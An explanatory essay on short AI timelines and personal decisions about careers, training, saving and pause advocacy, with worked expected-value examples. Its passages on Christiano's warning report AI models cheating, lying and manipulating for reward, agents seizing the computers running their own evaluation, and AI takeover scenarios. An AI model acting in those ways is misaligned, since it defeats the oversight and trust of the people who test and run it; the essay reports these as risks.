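# Short AI Timelines and Personal Choices: Whether to Act Urgently, Hedge or Carry On

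## What short timelines are and which choices they bear on

An artificial intelligence (AI) timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do nearly all the mental work that people do for pay. People with short timelines expect this within about three years. If they are right, a student who starts a doctorate this autumn may find that the degree is no longer useful by the time they finish it. But someone who drops out of university or empties a pension because of the forecast has to live with the consequences for decades if it is wrong.

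What one person should do given such an expectation used to be a question for a small circle, mostly people who work on the risks of AI or are thinking of doing so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) brought it to a wider public in November 2026. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that AI was already speeding up the development of new AI at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Some well-known forecasters then brought their dates forward, though according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most worried people still place the gravest risks a few years away rather than a few months.

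### A spread of dates

Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution: so much chance for 2027, so much for 2028, and so on, with some left over for never. In conversation it usually shrinks to its median, the year by which the speaker gives even odds. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), thinks this does real damage. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's single likeliest year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030. He also gave one chance in ten to arrival within a year, and one in ten to some date after 2050. Most people who heard "four years" would have taken him to mean something like three to five. (Kokotajlo has since brought his dates forward, which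 does not affect Ord's point about the shape.)

Two people can agree on the median date for an AI milestone and still have different chances of finishing the same plan before it arrives. Suppose that at the end of 2026 Anna and Ben both name 2032 as their median. Anna gives 5% to arrival before 2030 and 5% to arrival after 2035, while Ben gives 30% to arrival before 2030 and 30% to arrival after 2041. Both are considering a three-year degree that would start now and a pension that pays out in thirty years. Anna has a 95% chance of finishing the degree in time, but she thinks the pension would pay out in a world she can't plan for. Ben has a 30% chance of graduating too late and the same chance of working at least another fifteen years in a recognisable economy, in which case he may want the pension very much. If F(t) is the chance that the milestone arrives within t years, a plan that needs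 t years finishes in time with probability 1 − F(t), and the median gives the value of F at only one point.

The meaning of "short" has also changed. Ord, following the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT "short timelines" meant something like ten to twenty years. Older advice for people with short timelines may therefore have been written for much longer timelines than the phrase now suggests.

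### Which milestone

Timelines also differ in the event they predict. It is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but authors define that term differently. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared two definitions in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI's is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Wikipedia's is AI that matches or surpasses people across virtually all cognitive tasks. The writer Dean Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, basically met OpenAI's definition already. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine profitably. Some people who plan around a three-year horizon prefer to define the threshold as AI able to perform 95% of the remote labour that existed in 2022, which one could at least imagine measuring. Fixing the year means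 that new kinds of job don't change the threshold.

From here on, unless otherwise noted, AGI means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do for pay. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at almost every mental task. The choice of definition can shift forecasts by decades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics' median forecast was 2047 under one definition of AGI and 2116 under another.

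The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, avoids the term where it can and uses a ladder of narrower milestones:

- An Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of a company that is trying to build AGI.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do the rest of the research as well. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, offer a test: the company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep the AI ones than have the best human team in the world with no AI.
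- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work.

An AI system may be able to do a job years before an employer hands the job over, so someone could be right that TED-AI will arrive in 2028 and still be earning a salary in 2038. Ord sets his own milestone, transformative AI, at the point where AI changes the world dramatically, such as by putting half of all people permanently out of work or doubling the rate of technological progress, because he thinks that point matters most for planning strategies and careers. VictorW, a commenter on the forum post *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* (CyrilB, 2025), guessed that even if 99% of fully remote jobs became automatable in six to eight years, displacing most workers might take another five to twenty.

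The point of no return is a different kind of milestone, and it may come early. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, describes it as the time after which human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change the outcome. He lists it separately from the time when AI systems are visibly in charge and the time when everybody is dead. He doubts there will be one identifiable moment but still finds the concept useful.

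So which date matters depends on the person. A researcher who wants to make AI safe has to watch for the arrival of the SAR, because companies would have little use for human research after it. An accountant with a mortgage cares about when firms stop hiring accountants. A campaigner has until the point of no return, regardless of the job market at the time.

### How AI research could speed itself up

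Much of the expectation of rapid change is based on automated AI research, the use of AI systems to develop better AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He reasoned that a machine better than people at such activities could therefore design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, whether the AI rewrites its own files or builds a new system.

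The AI Futures Project models the automation of AI research in stages. AI first takes over coding, which speeds up experiments. It then acquires what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. After that, the pace of progress depends on whether research ability grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first doubling of AI capability takes twelve months. If each further doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, ten doublings take under four years. If each takes a quarter longer than the one before, they take about thirty-three years. A limited supply of computing power for experiments can also slow progress. In the group's simulations, the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes the acceleration stalls until more computing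 power arrives.

There is some evidence about the beginning of the process. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers still ran the work and used the models largely as assistants. Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remain significantly uncertain.

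For a private person, the speed matters mainly because it affects how much warning they get. If the loop keeps going, large changes could come within months of unmistakable signs, which is too little time to retrain, but there may be years to react if it stalls.

### Losing control suddenly or slowly

Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to decide their own future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts two accounts of how this might happen. In the conventional one, familiar from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI systems seize control rapidly in a recognisable takeover. In the newer one, people lose influence gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies and states serve people tolerably well in part because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Once AI does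 the work more cheaply, a firm that insists on human staff loses to one that doesn't, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Each loss of influence makes the next one harder to resist, because people would need their political power to protect their economic power, and vice versa. Eventually humans are unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", even though no AI system has plotted against them.

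Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich through shares or state payments, while their influence over the economy shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

People who warn that humanity may soon lose control don't always make clear what they mean. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project worried that humans might lose control of the future within three to twelve months. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon complained that some people use such phrases for human extinction and others for something like gradual disempowerment. The difference matters to a household because savings are useless to a family that does not survive a takeover, but might be most of what the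 family lives on under relative disempowerment.

### Reasons for changing course

Someone who accepts a short timeline might change their life to improve the outcome for everyone, to protect themselves and their family, or to live consistently with what they say they believe. These motives are easy to confuse. CyrilB quotes a passage according to which working against AI catastrophe no longer takes any goodwill towards humanity and "requires only a sense of self-preservation".

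It is doubtful that self-protection alone gives most people a reason to work in AI safety. Suppose that a career in the field lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Across eight billion people, this would save 8,000 lives in expectation, which many would think worth a career. But the person doing the work would improve their own odds by only one in a million, and hardly anyone would change jobs for that. People concerned only with protecting themselves would more naturally think about savings, employable skills and where to live. On the last of these, Ulf Graf, a university teacher who answered CyrilB, mentioned that his parents own four houses in a Swedish forest, though he intended to carry on as always.

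Consistency gives a person who forecasts AGI in three years but plans for forty a reason to change their plans, or equally their forecast if they find they never quite believed it. Some apparent inconsistencies disappear when you consider the whole range of possible dates. Ben, who puts a 30% chance on dates after 2041, can pay into a pension without hypocrisy. A person can also accept one sort of reason and not the others. Nithin Ravi, another of those who replied, described making altruistic decisions with near-term AGI in mind and otherwise just trying to stay sane from day to day.

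### The choices, and a split for working through them

The most discussed choice is whether to leave one's present job to work on AI, and whether to do so now or after some preparation. Preparation builds career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make later work more effective, but it helps only if there is time left to use them. Studying for a degree raises the same problem more sharply, since most of the benefit comes after graduation. Short timelines also bear on how much to save, spend, borrow or give away, because they put both future wages and future prices in doubt.

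Raising children takes two decades, and biology limits how long people can wait for the uncertainty to clear before having them. Choices about health include whether to work long hours and lose sleep, and whether to keep up habits whose benefits come late in life. People can also take public action by voting, giving, protesting, or pressing companies and governments for what is now called pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development without necessarily stopping it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

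Option value and hedging come up in all of these. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. For example, a student who takes a leave of absence keeps the option of returning, which a student who withdraws may lose. Hedging means choosing a plan, or a mix of plans, that works acceptably whether the milestone comes early or late.

The worked examples assume a 30% chance of the early world, where AGI arrives within three years, a 40% chance of the middle world, where it takes three to fifteen years, and a 30% chance of the late world, where it arrives later or never. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Lifland and colleagues would give the early world a higher probability, at least if nobody deliberately slows development. Ord, who puts about a 10% chance on transformative AI within three years, would give it a lower one.

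If the middle 40% is spread evenly across its twelve years, the median is nine years away. A person with these numbers does not have short timelines in the usual sense, but still faces a 30% chance that AGI comes before a three-year plan is complete. The probability of finishing a four-year degree before AGI is about two-thirds. If three years pass without AGI, the probability of the middle world rises to 57% and that of the late world to 43%.

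Where effort should go depends on leverage as well as probability. Leverage is how much one more unit of effort changes the outcome, and it may differ from world to world. The early world has a 30% probability, but if an hour of work does twice as much good there as in either of the others, that world accounts for 46% of the hour's expected effect. If the hour does half as much good there, the share is 18%.

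## The case for urgent action

The argument that short timelines call for urgent action has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that can take over AI research may arrive within a year or two, with superintelligence soon after.
2. What people do before then can still change how things turn out.
3. Work that bears fruit only after the point of no return does nothing to change the outcome.
4. So people who want a better outcome should replace work that pays off later with work that pays off sooner.

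This applies only to efforts to influence how AI turns out. Other pursuits, such as piano lessons, may still be worthwhile after the point of no return if people are alive to enjoy them.

The word "may" in the first premise covers a wide range of probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of arrival within a year at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% can both accept all four steps, but it would be strange for them to make the same changes to their lives.

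### Advice for a three-year timeline

Nikola Jurkovic, who works on AI safety, wrote *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* in December 2024, when his median estimate for the arrival of AGI was the end of 2027. He had run workshops on the subject and included ideas from about fifty participants, though most of the advice is his own.

He splits the three years into two periods. In 2025 and 2026, people still do most of the work at AI companies, so the priority is to find safe ways of handing research over to AI agents. From 2027 the agents do most of it, and humans mainly decide what the agents should work on and how much computing power goes to safety. By the end of 2028 humans can't contribute to the technical research at all. Jurkovic thinks people should plan around the same timeline by listing what to get done by the end of each year, and should leave anything that can wait until after AGI,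 because AGI can do it.

That last point gives a second reason to discount late work, separate from the point of no return. Safety research finished in 2029 may come too late to prevent a takeover. If things have gone well, an AI system may already have done the same research.

Jurkovic's general rule is to "speedrun everything", a video game term for finishing as fast as possible. He suggests that people who plan to do X so that they can do Y later consider trying Y now. His example is someone who intends to spend a year at an irrelevant machine-learning company to earn the credentials for a job at an AGI company. He suggests they consider applying to the AGI company straight away, or look for a much faster way in. An application takes a few evenings and a rejection usually leaves the original plan intact, so this is reasonable advice even for someone who thinks short timelines are unlikely.

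Jurkovic believes that only a few places will have much influence, mainly the leading AI companies and the US government. He leaves the wider AI safety community off his list of important players because he thinks outsiders without money, connections or expertise won't have much leverage. He suggests that researchers outside the companies multiply the importance of their topic by the probability that a company will use the results. With invented numbers, a dull problem worth 10 units with a 50% chance of adoption beats a more exciting one worth 100 with a 2% chance. His rough test is whether employees would share the work on their company's internal chat.

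He expected the government to put the companies under strict oversight, so he told readers to stay eligible for a security clearance by avoiding drugs, debt and unnecessary foreign contacts. He also wanted people to write plans for this intervention in advance, because he expected a burst of political will in 2025 or 2026 and feared that officials without the relevant expertise would otherwise improvise.

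He doesn't dismiss work that would be useful only if AGI comes late, but thinks people should value it less than they would on a 20-year timeline. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives examples of work that would lose value. Outreach to school and university students is worth much less if AGI comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035. The same is true of supporting candidates for junior political office, who need years to reach influential posts.

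Jurkovic later moved his median back by two years but said he still endorsed the recommended actions. One reviewer disagreed that long timelines were unlikely but still found the post fairly sane and sober. Another reader questioned the link between AGI and the deadline, suggesting that a system that met Jurkovic's remote-labour definition of AGI might still struggle with the low-level code that much AI research depends on. In that case, AI could do most office work some time before it could speed up its own development, leaving more time to act.

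### Christiano's warning

By November 2026 the first premise had much more support, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. METR's central estimate was a doubling, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project now gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

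That month, in three public lectures and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would run things as humans do now, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one citizen against the US military. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a key training technique behind ChatGPT, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself.

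Christiano expects AI to automate more and more of its own development, which could bring very large gains in ability within a year or two. Current training methods reward models for high scores, and models increasingly cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He compares a possible takeover to the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. Those agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for a complete takeover, but he fears that much more capable agents might do both.

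thezvi quotes the probabilities Christiano gave in the interview:

- If development continues without slowing, there is maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.
- The risk over the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%. It is significantly more than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed, without precautions that would slow them down.

In the lectures he added that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the odds of a takeover would be roughly even. That estimate has no one-year limit. He hopes the real figure is much lower because he doesn't expect developers to take the fastest path, but he still considers the risk exceptionally high with realistic policy responses. He stresses that all such numbers are subjective, since there is no quantitative model or set of comparable past events to base them on.

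So even Christiano thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that a year will pass without superintelligence if nobody slows down. His case for acting now depends less on the median date than on how bad a 10% risk is and how long it takes to prepare to slow down. He thinks the leading companies' security is so weak that if one of them built a dangerous system and held it back, someone might steal it, and the company would then be racing against the thief. He therefore wants developers to slow down now, while they build the security and oversight that would let them stop later. Nobody knows when those preparations will be needed, and if they take two years, they have to start two years before then.

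Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with Christiano, thinks many people will balk at the step from an incident like Hugging Face to a takeover. He lists several ways such an incident could end better. For example, the AI might get its reward and stop seeking more control, or people might notice the problem in time to fix it. There is also evidence against very rapid progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam points out that the length of real tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario predicted.

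### Advice for a one-year timeline

In mid-November, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gave a median estimate of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Jurkovic expected AI to automate and accelerate AI research dramatically during 2027. He argues that if the leading company has not solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) by the time its systems are rapidly improving themselves, then in a substantial share of cases only a pause or very aggressive pacing within six to twelve months (by some point between May and November 2027) would avert catastrophe.

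He thinks that most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on plans unlikely to pay off by then. Their work might be valuable if AI progress took longer. A programme that prepares graduates for government jobs, for instance, could do a lot of good by 2032 and almost none by next autumn. He suggests that they switch to one of three things:

- **Lab advocacy** means getting AI companies to pause, or to pace themselves aggressively, without government involvement.
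- **California lobbying** means working for a state law or executive order that imposes a pause or aggressive pacing.
- **Federal lobbying** means asking Congress or the Trump administration to do the same, but only if an incident about ten times as severe as Hugging Face happens within six months.

He thinks technical people outside the companies should prepare for a pause by measuring AI progress, how far AI has automated AI research, and how companies divide up their computing power. Without these measurements, it would be hard to tell whether a company was keeping to a pause. He also wants outside assessors to work inside the companies, where they could investigate incidents and look for hidden abilities or signs that models are pursuing the wrong goals. Employees can help by giving the assessors access and time.

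Jurkovic still wants some people to work on alignment and on controlling the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence comes soon anyway. This includes persuading companies to make sacrifices for safety, such as giving safety work more computing power or keeping their models' written reasoning in a form that people can monitor.

In 2024 he mostly advised people to get inside the few organisations that mattered. Now he wants most nontechnical people to put pressure on those organisations or lobby a state government. The shorter deadline probably explains much of the change, since it can take months to get a job at an AI company and longer to gain any say there. His aim has also shifted from making the handover to AI go well towards postponing it. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, explains this shift by saying he has not seen any plan that would make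 superintelligence likely to go well if it were built in 2027.

### Whether a pause could come in time

Leaving slow work for fast work makes little sense if the fast work cannot succeed, so the conclusion depends partly on how promising these three options are.

Lab advocates have many sympathisers inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. On 30 November the heads of several companies also called for limits. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic had recently delayed its next model's pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, by six weeks. This shows that a company can slow down without a law requiring it, but a six-week delay is much less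 than a pause.

But the companies say they can't do much more alone. The employees' statement describes intense competitive pressure against slowing down unilaterally, and Anthropic's Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes one way round this. A company stops work on making its models more capable, on terms that suit its own organisation, and moves the staff to alignment and products. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, it can start training again. The company would lose much less this way than by stopping for good. Irving doubts it would be easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do, because the company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions.

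Some people who want a global pause still think pressure on individual companies could backfire. thezvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises and disputes one version of this objection. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, in which case survival may depend on having companies that take alignment seriously. He argues that telling those companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do would damage this fallback. The objection doesn't apply to asking several companies to pause together, or to asking one for the sort of temporary pause that Irving describes.

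Lobbying in California has some precedent. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, interviewed Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode when she was 15. Encode has since helped pass AI safety laws in California and New York. But Revanur has done this work for about six years, and a law that halted frontier development would be far more drastic than anything either state has passed. An executive order would be quicker if the governor were willing.

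Getting Congress to act looks harder. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks this would be very hard at today's level of concern. His view supports Jurkovic's decision to make federal lobbying conditional on a major incident. Wiblin is more hopeful about narrower measures, such as making companies protect their models from theft before they train more powerful ones. That would provide some of the security Christiano thinks a later pause would need.

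A pause within a year therefore looks unlikely by any of these means. Advocates can reply that the stakes are high enough to justify trying anyway. Whether that justifies changing jobs depends on what a person would give up and how likely they think the early deadline is.

### How short the timeline has to be

The premise that people can still affect the outcome doesn't depend on a short timeline. Christiano's estimates support this premise, since he thinks the risk of an AI takeover depends heavily on how fast developers go. Some people reply that the outcome is already settled, whether good or bad. Even if they are wrong, that doesn't show how much difference one person can make.

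Whether the premise about late work holds depends on which disaster a person fears. In a takeover like the one Christiano describes, the point of no return could come soon after superintelligence, or even before it. Gradual disempowerment would leave more time. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives even odds that AI will take at least ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them. Until then, governments would still need human workers. A campaigner who mainly fears gradual disempowerment could reasonably choose a plan that needs five years.

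The probabilities matter most in the step from these premises to the conclusion. A policy researcher, for example, might have to choose between finishing a project that will produce results in two years and switching to work that will produce them within months. If the project is worth 1 when finished before the point of no return and nothing otherwise, and p is the chance that the point of no return comes first, then the project's expected value is 1 − p. How valuable the quick work must be to beat the project depends on whether the quick work would still be useful if AI progress turned out to be slow.

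| Chance that the point of no return comes first | Quick work must be worth more than this if it helps in every case | Quick work must be worth more than this if it helps only when AI comes early |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 9 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |

If there is a 10% chance that AI comes early, quick work that helps in every case has to be almost as good as the finished slow project to be the better choice, so short timelines matter only when the two are nearly equal. Quick work that helps only if AI comes early has to be nine times as good as the slow project. If the chance is 50%, work that helps in every case has to be only a little more than half as good as the slow project, and work that helps only if AI comes early has to be slightly better than it.

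Much of Jurkovic's 2024 advice makes sense even if the chance of short timelines is only 10%. It takes little effort to make a plan for each year, or to apply now for a job you had meant to apply for later. Some of the technical work he recommends, such as measuring how much of AI research AI is doing, also makes sense at 10%, because the measurements would still be useful in 2035. The think tank IFP finds it unclear how much acceleration automated AI research will bring, but concludes that governments should take some preparatory steps. Even people with late medians may accept a 10% chance of short timelines. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts his median for AGI at 2034 but gives a 25% chance of it by 2027.

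Jurkovic's claim that most nontechnical safety workers should change what they do is much harder to justify. A campaign for a pause by next November loses much of its value if 2027 is uneventful, so it belongs nearer to the last column of the table. A 10% chance of an early point of no return could justify a few well-placed people running such a campaign. For most of the field to join them, the chance would have to be close to 50%, or the campaign would have to be far more valuable than the work it replaced.

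In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz expects some people to treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that people worried about AI were wrong about everything. He thinks this would be unfair to anyone who had only given a probability, though he accepts that they should lose some credibility. A campaigner who has told the public that the deadline is November 2027 would presumably lose more credibility.

A 10% chance might justify pausing, not just preparing to pause, if a pause would do little harm. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that regulating AI too heavily would do tiny harm compared with regulating it too lightly. She also thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it. If she is right, the exact date hardly matters to the case for stopping. IFP is more cautious, partly because a slowdown would also delay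 the benefits of more advanced AI. They disagree about how much harm delay would do, so two people with the same timeline could still disagree about whether to pause.

### People without relevant skills

Jurkovic wrote mostly for people who already work on AI safety or hope to. If people in other jobs, such as bus drivers, find the argument convincing, it is less obvious what they should do.

With three years left, someone who learned quickly and found a direct route into the field might be able to retrain. With one year left, the argument for acting urgently is a reason not to retrain, because a two-year course in machine learning, like a two-year policy project, would pay off too late. So although shorter timelines are more worrying, they weaken the case for changing careers for people who would need long training.

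The remaining options are mostly public action. In his introduction to Christiano's lectures, Wiblin mainly recommends that people who can take a full-time job on some part of the problem do so. He accepts that most people can't, and asks them to speak up loudly, publicly and frankly instead.

Contacting a representative may help. Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. But he ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the issues behind the voter backlash in the 2026 elections. Politicians may therefore know that voters are uneasy about AI but not expect them to do much about it. A letter or a visit to a representative's office would be evidence that at least one voter will act.

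A letter from the bus driver probably won't change anything, but it takes an evening to write and would be worth sending even if AGI were ten years away. Some people can do more than they assume, because lobbying a state government takes organisers, persuasive speakers and people who know their local legislator, none of whom need to understand how a model works. But the argument gives the driver no reason to quit a job or spend the family's savings unless doing so would make a particular piece of work possible.

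## The case for planning across early and late dates

People who don't know when AGI will arrive can choose plans by how well they do over the whole range of possible dates. Ord makes the fullest case for this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He thinks most people should have broad timelines, which leave a real chance for both next year and the 2050s, rather than short or long ones. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away, with a 10% chance on either side.

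### Why the range should be wide

Ord starts from the fact that well-informed people still disagree. In January 2025 Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of dates has to believe that equally knowledgeable people who disagree have almost no chance of judging the matter better. But when two equally good judges disagree, each is the less accurate one about half the time. They may also come from different fields, so neither can easily assess what the other knows.

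Many individual forecasters also give wide ranges. When Epoch AI summarised the leading estimates in 2023, every one had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 by US presidential term. The current term gets 28%, the next 35%, the one after 13% and all later terms 24%. The next term is the most likely, but someone who planned only for it would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

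Forecasters may have thought harder about early dates than late ones, which would weaken this evidence. Someone who has modelled a rapid takeoff in detail may add a long tail of later dates mostly out of caution. The cause of a delay also matters, because people can use the extra years to prepare if a treaty holds AI up, but can do much less if a war does.

Ord wrote before METR's report on Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz says led Lifland to move his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The shift could mean that the evidence has narrowed the range of plausible dates, or equally that a careful forecaster's range should have been wide, since one report could move the middle of it by three years. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks it is a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no significant chance, but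 he also worries that some people now treat it as the baseline.

A forecast can cover a wide range of dates and still favor early ones. Just as Anna and Ben shared a median, two people can share an 80% interval and still assign very different probabilities to the next three years.

### Putting a value on a plan

To compare plans over a range of dates, multiply the value of each plan in each world by the probability of that world, then add up the results:

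V(plan) = P(early) × V(plan, early) + P(middle) × V(plan, middle) + P(late) × V(plan, late)

Suppose a graduate could start working on AI policy now or train for five years first. Starting now does 10 units of good in every world. Training first does no good in the early world, where AGI arrives before the training ends, and 25 units in the other two.

| Plan | Early world (30%) | Middle world (40%) | Late world (30%) | Expected value |
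|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Train for five years | 0 | 25 | 25 | 17.5 |

Training is better, even with a 30% chance that it is wasted. If p is the probability of the early world, training is worth 25 × (1 − p), which falls to 10, the value of starting work now, when p reaches 60%. Above 60%, starting work now is better for the graduate.

The policy researcher's choice between a two-year project and quicker work follows the same rule. If the slow option does r times as much good as the quick one when it finishes in time, and no good otherwise, it is better when the chance of finishing too late is below 1 − 1/r. That limit is 20% for a slow option that does 25% more good and 90% for one that does ten times as much. The choice can therefore depend as much on a guess about how much better the slow option is as on a forecast of AI timelines.

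The example slightly overstates the value of training. The middle world begins after three years, so AGI could arrive there before a five-year course ends. A newly trained person also needs time to become useful. If the benefit of training builds up evenly over the five years after the course, and AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the middle world, training is worth about 15.6 in that world and its expected value falls to 13.75. Training is still better than starting now, but the break-even chance of an early world drops to about 49%, if the middle and late worlds keep the same proportions.

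Someone who puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 65%, the top of the AI Futures Project's range, should start now under either calculation. Someone who shares Ord's view that there is about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years should train. The values in the formula can also be changed to account for effort mattering more in some worlds than in others.

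### What slow projects can achieve

After finishing *The Precipice*, his book on risks to humanity's survival, Ord thought there wasn't time to write another. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, including a year or more after publication. With a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. By the rule above, it only has to be a quarter better than whatever else he would do to be worth writing.

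Some five-year projects may lose more than that. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord puts the loss at 20% to 50% of expected value. He thinks this hardly matters if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative. His examples include founding an organisation or a research field, building a movement, and rising to a senior post in government.

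Ord's best example is Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give part of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that it has done thousands of times as much good as he would have done by giving alone. But most new organisations don't grow like this, and nobody can pick out the successes beforehand, so a founder who estimates r has to include the failed attempts in the average. Ord's overall guess is that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. He has no data for this, but points out that people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

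The later AI arrives, the more the world will have changed. By 2035 the US will have had at least one change of president, other companies may lead the field, and China may make many more of its own chips. Ord told Wiblin that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if timelines were two years, but might be the most important project of all if they were ten. He also suggests some easy changes in behaviour for people who take late dates seriously. They should spend less time on the daily AI news, be slower to compromise their values to please whoever now runs the leading companies, and be more careful about claims that would discredit them if AI came late.

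Work aimed at an early AGI usually keeps much of its value if AGI is late, whereas slow work that misses the deadline may be worth nothing. This is a good argument for focusing on early dates. The table already includes this advantage, since starting now is worth 10 in every world, and slow work is still the better choice when its payoff is large enough. Some urgent work also does harm if AGI is late. For example, a company that builds frontier AI because it expects somebody to do so soon anyway might bring the date forward.

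Ord suspects that people in AI safety have gone beyond hedging against early AI and are betting on it. But plenty of research on problems AI may cause, other than misalignment, assumes that society will have years to use the results. If AGI comes in 2028, much of that research cannot solve anything unless somebody first obtains a pause in AI development. So there may be too many plans that assume an early date and too many that ignore the possibility.

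### When to prepare and when to do the work

In July 2014, long before the present worries about short AI timelines, Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* when an hour of work does the most good against threats of human extinction or permanent collapse.

Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what would help while a threat is still far off. Someone might spend ten years on one AI safety technique, then discover that the danger lay elsewhere or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

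Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner prevents more wasted effort. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to go through many stages in order, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

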